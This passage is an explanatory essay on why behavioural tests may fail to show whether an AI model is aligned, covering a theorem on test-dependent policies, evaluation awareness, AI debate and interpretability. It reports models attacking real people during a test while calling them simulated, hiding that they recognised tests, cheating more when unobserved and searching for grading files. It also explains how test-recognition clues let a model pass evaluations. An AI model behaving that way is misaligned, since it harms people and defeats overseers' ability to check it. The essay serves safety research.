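The calculation also assumes that the developer tests one finished system. Suppose she makes 20 versions, each of which fails 0.1% of the time. Each has a 5% chance of passing every test, so the chance that at least one version passes them all is 64%. If she retrains a model until it passes, she needs fresh tests for the final version.

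Most importantly, the tests have to resemble actual use, because the limit depends on random draws from the situations that matter, just as Horning's result depended on random sentences. Testing in the right situations is still not enough if the system can recognise a test. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during those tests. Repeating the official test would never have exposed this. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

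### A theorem about behavioural tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that the same difficulty can arise with AI. His theorem has three conditions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- The policies the model might have include some that depend on signs of being tested.
- Two of these policies behave identically in every situation the tester observes, but differently elsewhere.

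If all three hold, the tests can't determine which of the two policies the model has. If only one policy is aligned, the model's alignment is underdetermined, as Ruth's wishes were. Santos-Grueiro also gives an example of a language model that behaves well when there are clear signs of a test and less reliably otherwise.

The proof is short because the third condition is almost enough to establish the result by itself. Two policies that behave identically throughout the tests give every possible set of results the same probability, so no interpretation of the results can tell them apart. The proof never uses the second condition, so a model that ignored signs of testing but misbehaved on one untried input would be just as hard to identify.

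Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell or tendency to suspect that it is being tested, can also make test results misleading. Random tests can't identify a model's policy, but they can still bound how often it fails if it can't distinguish tests from use. A model that can distinguish them may pass every test and then fail often on the same requests in use.

The checks from Gold's theorem narrow the result further. For every finite set of tests, two policies exist that the tests can't tell apart, but it doesn't follow that training would produce the bad one. Santos-Grueiro says his argument assumes no inductive bias that fixes how the model behaves outside the tests, and he doesn't present it as a universal impossibility result. The goal is also strict, because the tester fails even if the two policies differ in one harmless reply, while a company may need only a low rate of serious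 failures.

Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between tests and use. Let *I* be the amount of information that the model's inputs carry about which setting it is in, when both are equally likely. Let *V* be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of behaviour. Then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

The model learns about its setting only through its inputs, so its actions can't depend on the setting more than the inputs do. If the inputs don't depend on the setting, *I* and *V* are both 0.

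Suppose the only clue is a feature that appears in 10% of real uses and never in tests. A model that used it to guess its setting would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% without it. Then *I* is about 0.036 (in natural units, where complete information is 0.69), and the formula gives an upper bound of 27 percentage points on the gap. The largest gap this clue can produce is 10 points, which is still serious because a model that misbehaved only when it saw the feature would pass every test and fail in 10% of uses. To keep the gap below 0.1 points, the feature would have to appear in fewer than one in a thousand uses. Making tests somewhat more realistic therefore gives only a weak guarantee against a model that exploits the remaining clues.

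### Do models know when they are being tested?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of episodes, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

Models don't always disclose that they have identified a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A developer who searched its written reasoning for such disclosures would have missed most of these cases.

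But a model can often suspect that it is being tested without being able to tell tests from real tasks. If it suspected a test in 96% of tests and also in 96% of real tasks, its suspicion would carry no information about which was which. This is a real possibility, because *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that some models write that they are in a simulation even during ordinary use. To know whether the theorem matters for a model, we also need to know how often it suspects a test in real use, and whether the suspicion changes what it does.

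There is some evidence that telling a model it is being tested changes its behavior. In a tentative experiment, the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task on which they could cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most telling change from an earlier post.

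Other results point the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the test or an incorrect one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. A model that misjudges the purpose of a test can therefore look less safe than it is.

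AISI ran into both problems after an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cybersecurity test while writing that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often models would attack people outside the task. Mythos 5 attempted this in 60% of runs. Of two later Claude models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 0%.

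The later models appear much better aligned, but they also recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 had raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from evaluation awareness. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

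OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed real people were at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real.

Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. In reconstructions of the incident, Mythos 5 often continued an attack even though, when questioned separately, it said the attack would harm real people.

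Evaluation awareness has already affected decisions about what tests can show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

OpenAI has tried to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the new model responds to the openings of conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed. OpenAI reports that this seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly, but that such tests represent only risks that are common enough in current use. The 3,000 clean tests had the same limit, since a sample of real conversations will usually miss a one-in-a-million failure. It will also miss failures that arise only when people start using a model in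 new ways.

### The difference between a parent and a misaligned AI

Parents don't choose their sentences to mislead a child, which is a good reason to doubt that Gold's worst case tells us much about children. It may tell us more about testing AI, because a misaligned AI might choose its behaviour to mislead its testers. The tester would then be in the position of Gold's learner, relying on data supplied by the system under test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests may try to appear harmless until it is in use.

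The model still has less power than Gold's adversary, who knows the learner's entire strategy. The model has only the clues in its inputs and whatever it learned about testing in training. It may also behave differently in tests without trying to mislead anyone, because it relies on a feature that tests happen to share. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers both deliberate and accidental differences, since they look the same to the tester. But accidental differences should be easier to detect by varying the tests, because the model isn't looking for new ways to recognise a test.

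Many alignment researchers plan for the worst case partly because an AI might deliberately deceive people. Suppose ten people review an AI's plans, and only one plan in a million contains a harm that they would miss. That would be reassuring if the AI picked plans at random, but it is much less so if the AI is searching for a plan that will get past them.

Assuming the worst can also make research easier. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is seldom true, because a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a way to train an AI, then tries to think of a plausible story in which that method produces a dangerously misaligned system. If he can, he looks for a different method without waiting to find out how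 likely the story is.

Unlikely failures can also add up. If a project could fail in 100 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, it has a 63% chance of failing in at least one of them. So it may be worth guarding against failures that would each be easy to dismiss.

None of this justifies assuming the worst in every case. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. It isn't designed to produce networks that will deceive their developers. Even if such networks could pass training, a developer will probably never get one if they are extremely rare among the networks that training finds, but she has an even chance if they make up half. The risk at this stage depends on how common they are, whereas Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns only whether they exist.

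Developers can make them more common by accident, because training a model to do well on tests may reward it for recognising tests as well as for behaving well. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 but 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. These models reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for the files used to grade them.

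A worst-case standard can also make a problem impossible to solve. If a system may behave in any way at all in new situations, regardless of how it behaved in old ones, no test is informative, including tests of bridges and medicines. And the policy that does best in the worst case may be useless in practice, like an assistant that refuses every request.

It therefore makes sense to assume the worst about the actions of a system that might be misaligned and able to plan around its overseers. Whether training is likely to produce such a system is a separate question that needs evidence.

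### Using one AI against another

A capable AI might search for arguments that fool a human judge, but another capable AI could search for the flaws in them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, a human decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying in such a debate would be harder than refuting a lie.

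They supported this with a result from complexity theory. A judge who can do only quick (polynomial-time) calculations can settle any question in NP by checking evidence from one AI, and any question in PSPACE by judging a debate between two AIs that both play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

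Chess shows how a debate can settle a claim that a judge could not check directly. Suppose one AI claims that White can force a win within 20 moves. If each side has about 30 options at every turn, there are about 10⁵⁹ possible games, far too many to check. Instead, the AI that made the claim can play White against the other AI, and the judge needs to know only the rules. White has a winning answer to everything Black tries if the claim is true, but a perfect Black will avoid losing within 20 moves if it is false. One game is enough because each player has already chosen the best of the alternatives.

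Irving and colleagues also tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When two AIs that could see the whole image chose the pixels to support their competing answers, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Debate is a counterexample to the idea that a judge must be as capable as the system it oversees. But a proof that something is possible needs the same checks as a proof that it is impossible. The proof for debate assumes perfect play, which for some questions in PSPACE may take more computation than any real AI could perform. Without perfect play, an honest debater with a correct answer might lose.

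### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this could happen in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater gives an argument with a great many steps. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but she can't tell which one. The dishonest debater may not know either.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large secret primes. He says it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. His opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so she has to guess which half to dispute. If she guesses wrong, the claim she disputes is true and she loses. If she guesses right, he divides that half in two and she has to guess again. Narrowing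 the range to one number takes about 1,000 guesses, so she has almost no chance of getting them all right.

In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but many questions have no quick test. The judge also can't just accept the complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, because someone arguing against a correct thousand-step proof could make the same complaint.

This problem doesn't arise in the 2018 theorem because a perfect debater would factor the number. Like Chater and Vitányi's result about an ideal learner, the theorem depends on a participant with more computing power than any real one has.

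### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

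The estimator therefore doesn't have to locate the flaw. In the example of the 600-digit number, it can assign each half a 50% chance of containing the smaller factor. A prover that can't factor the number can't tell which estimate is too high and which too low, so it can't exploit the estimator's ignorance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

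The proof needs an added assumption called stability. Roughly, a correct claim must have an argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities assigned to its parts are slightly wrong.

Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be true. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9%, the whole argument appears to have only a 37% chance of being right. The prover can't do much about this, because it can show only that any one estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point. This argument isn't stable, whereas one that rests on 1,000 independent observations, and would hold if any 600 of them were correct, is stable because slightly lower estimates for each observation would hardly affect its conclusion.

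The assumption therefore requires that the questions we want to ask have answers supported by stable arguments, and that an honest prover can find those arguments. Many scientific conclusions rest on several independent lines of evidence. Long mathematical proofs usually don't, so one wrong step can ruin them, but a proof checker can examine each step, and then the estimates aren't needed. The difficult cases are long arguments that no program can check, such as an argument that a complicated research plan is safe. Nobody has shown that questions of this kind generally have stable arguments, and where they don't, an honest prover may lose.

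The theorem also assumes that people judge the simplest claims correctly. If they share a mistaken belief, a debater can win by relying on it. Even a perfect debate only establishes which answer is right. Developers can use debate to give a model accurate feedback during training, but the model might still act differently when no opponent is there to challenge it.

### What access to the model's internals could add

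Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns testers who see only behaviour. Two models can give the same answers in every test for different reasons. For example, one might work out whether it is being tested and use that to decide what to do, while the other never does. Developers can look for these reasons inside the models.

Anthropic already checks whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. Its investigators use tools that read the model's internal activity during simulated tasks, and another model scores how much this awareness shaped its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the score was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that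 information, readers can't correct the test results for its effect.

Researchers can measure how evaluation awareness affects behaviour by changing a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's activity to make it behave more as it would in actual use. Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour. Ordinary tests had therefore made those models' behaviour look better than it was.

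If behaviour stays the same after such a change, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers may have removed only some of the model's awareness or disturbed something else that affects its behaviour. Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody has established how to tell whether an internal feature reflects robust alignment or just a habit that works in tests. Anyone trying to prove this for every possible network would also face the hardness results about verification, but those results don't prevent useful findings about one network.

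Internal access could also help in debates by showing that a debater doesn't believe its own claim. It helps less with obfuscated arguments, because if the dishonest debater doesn't know which step is wrong, researchers can't find the step by reading its internal activity.
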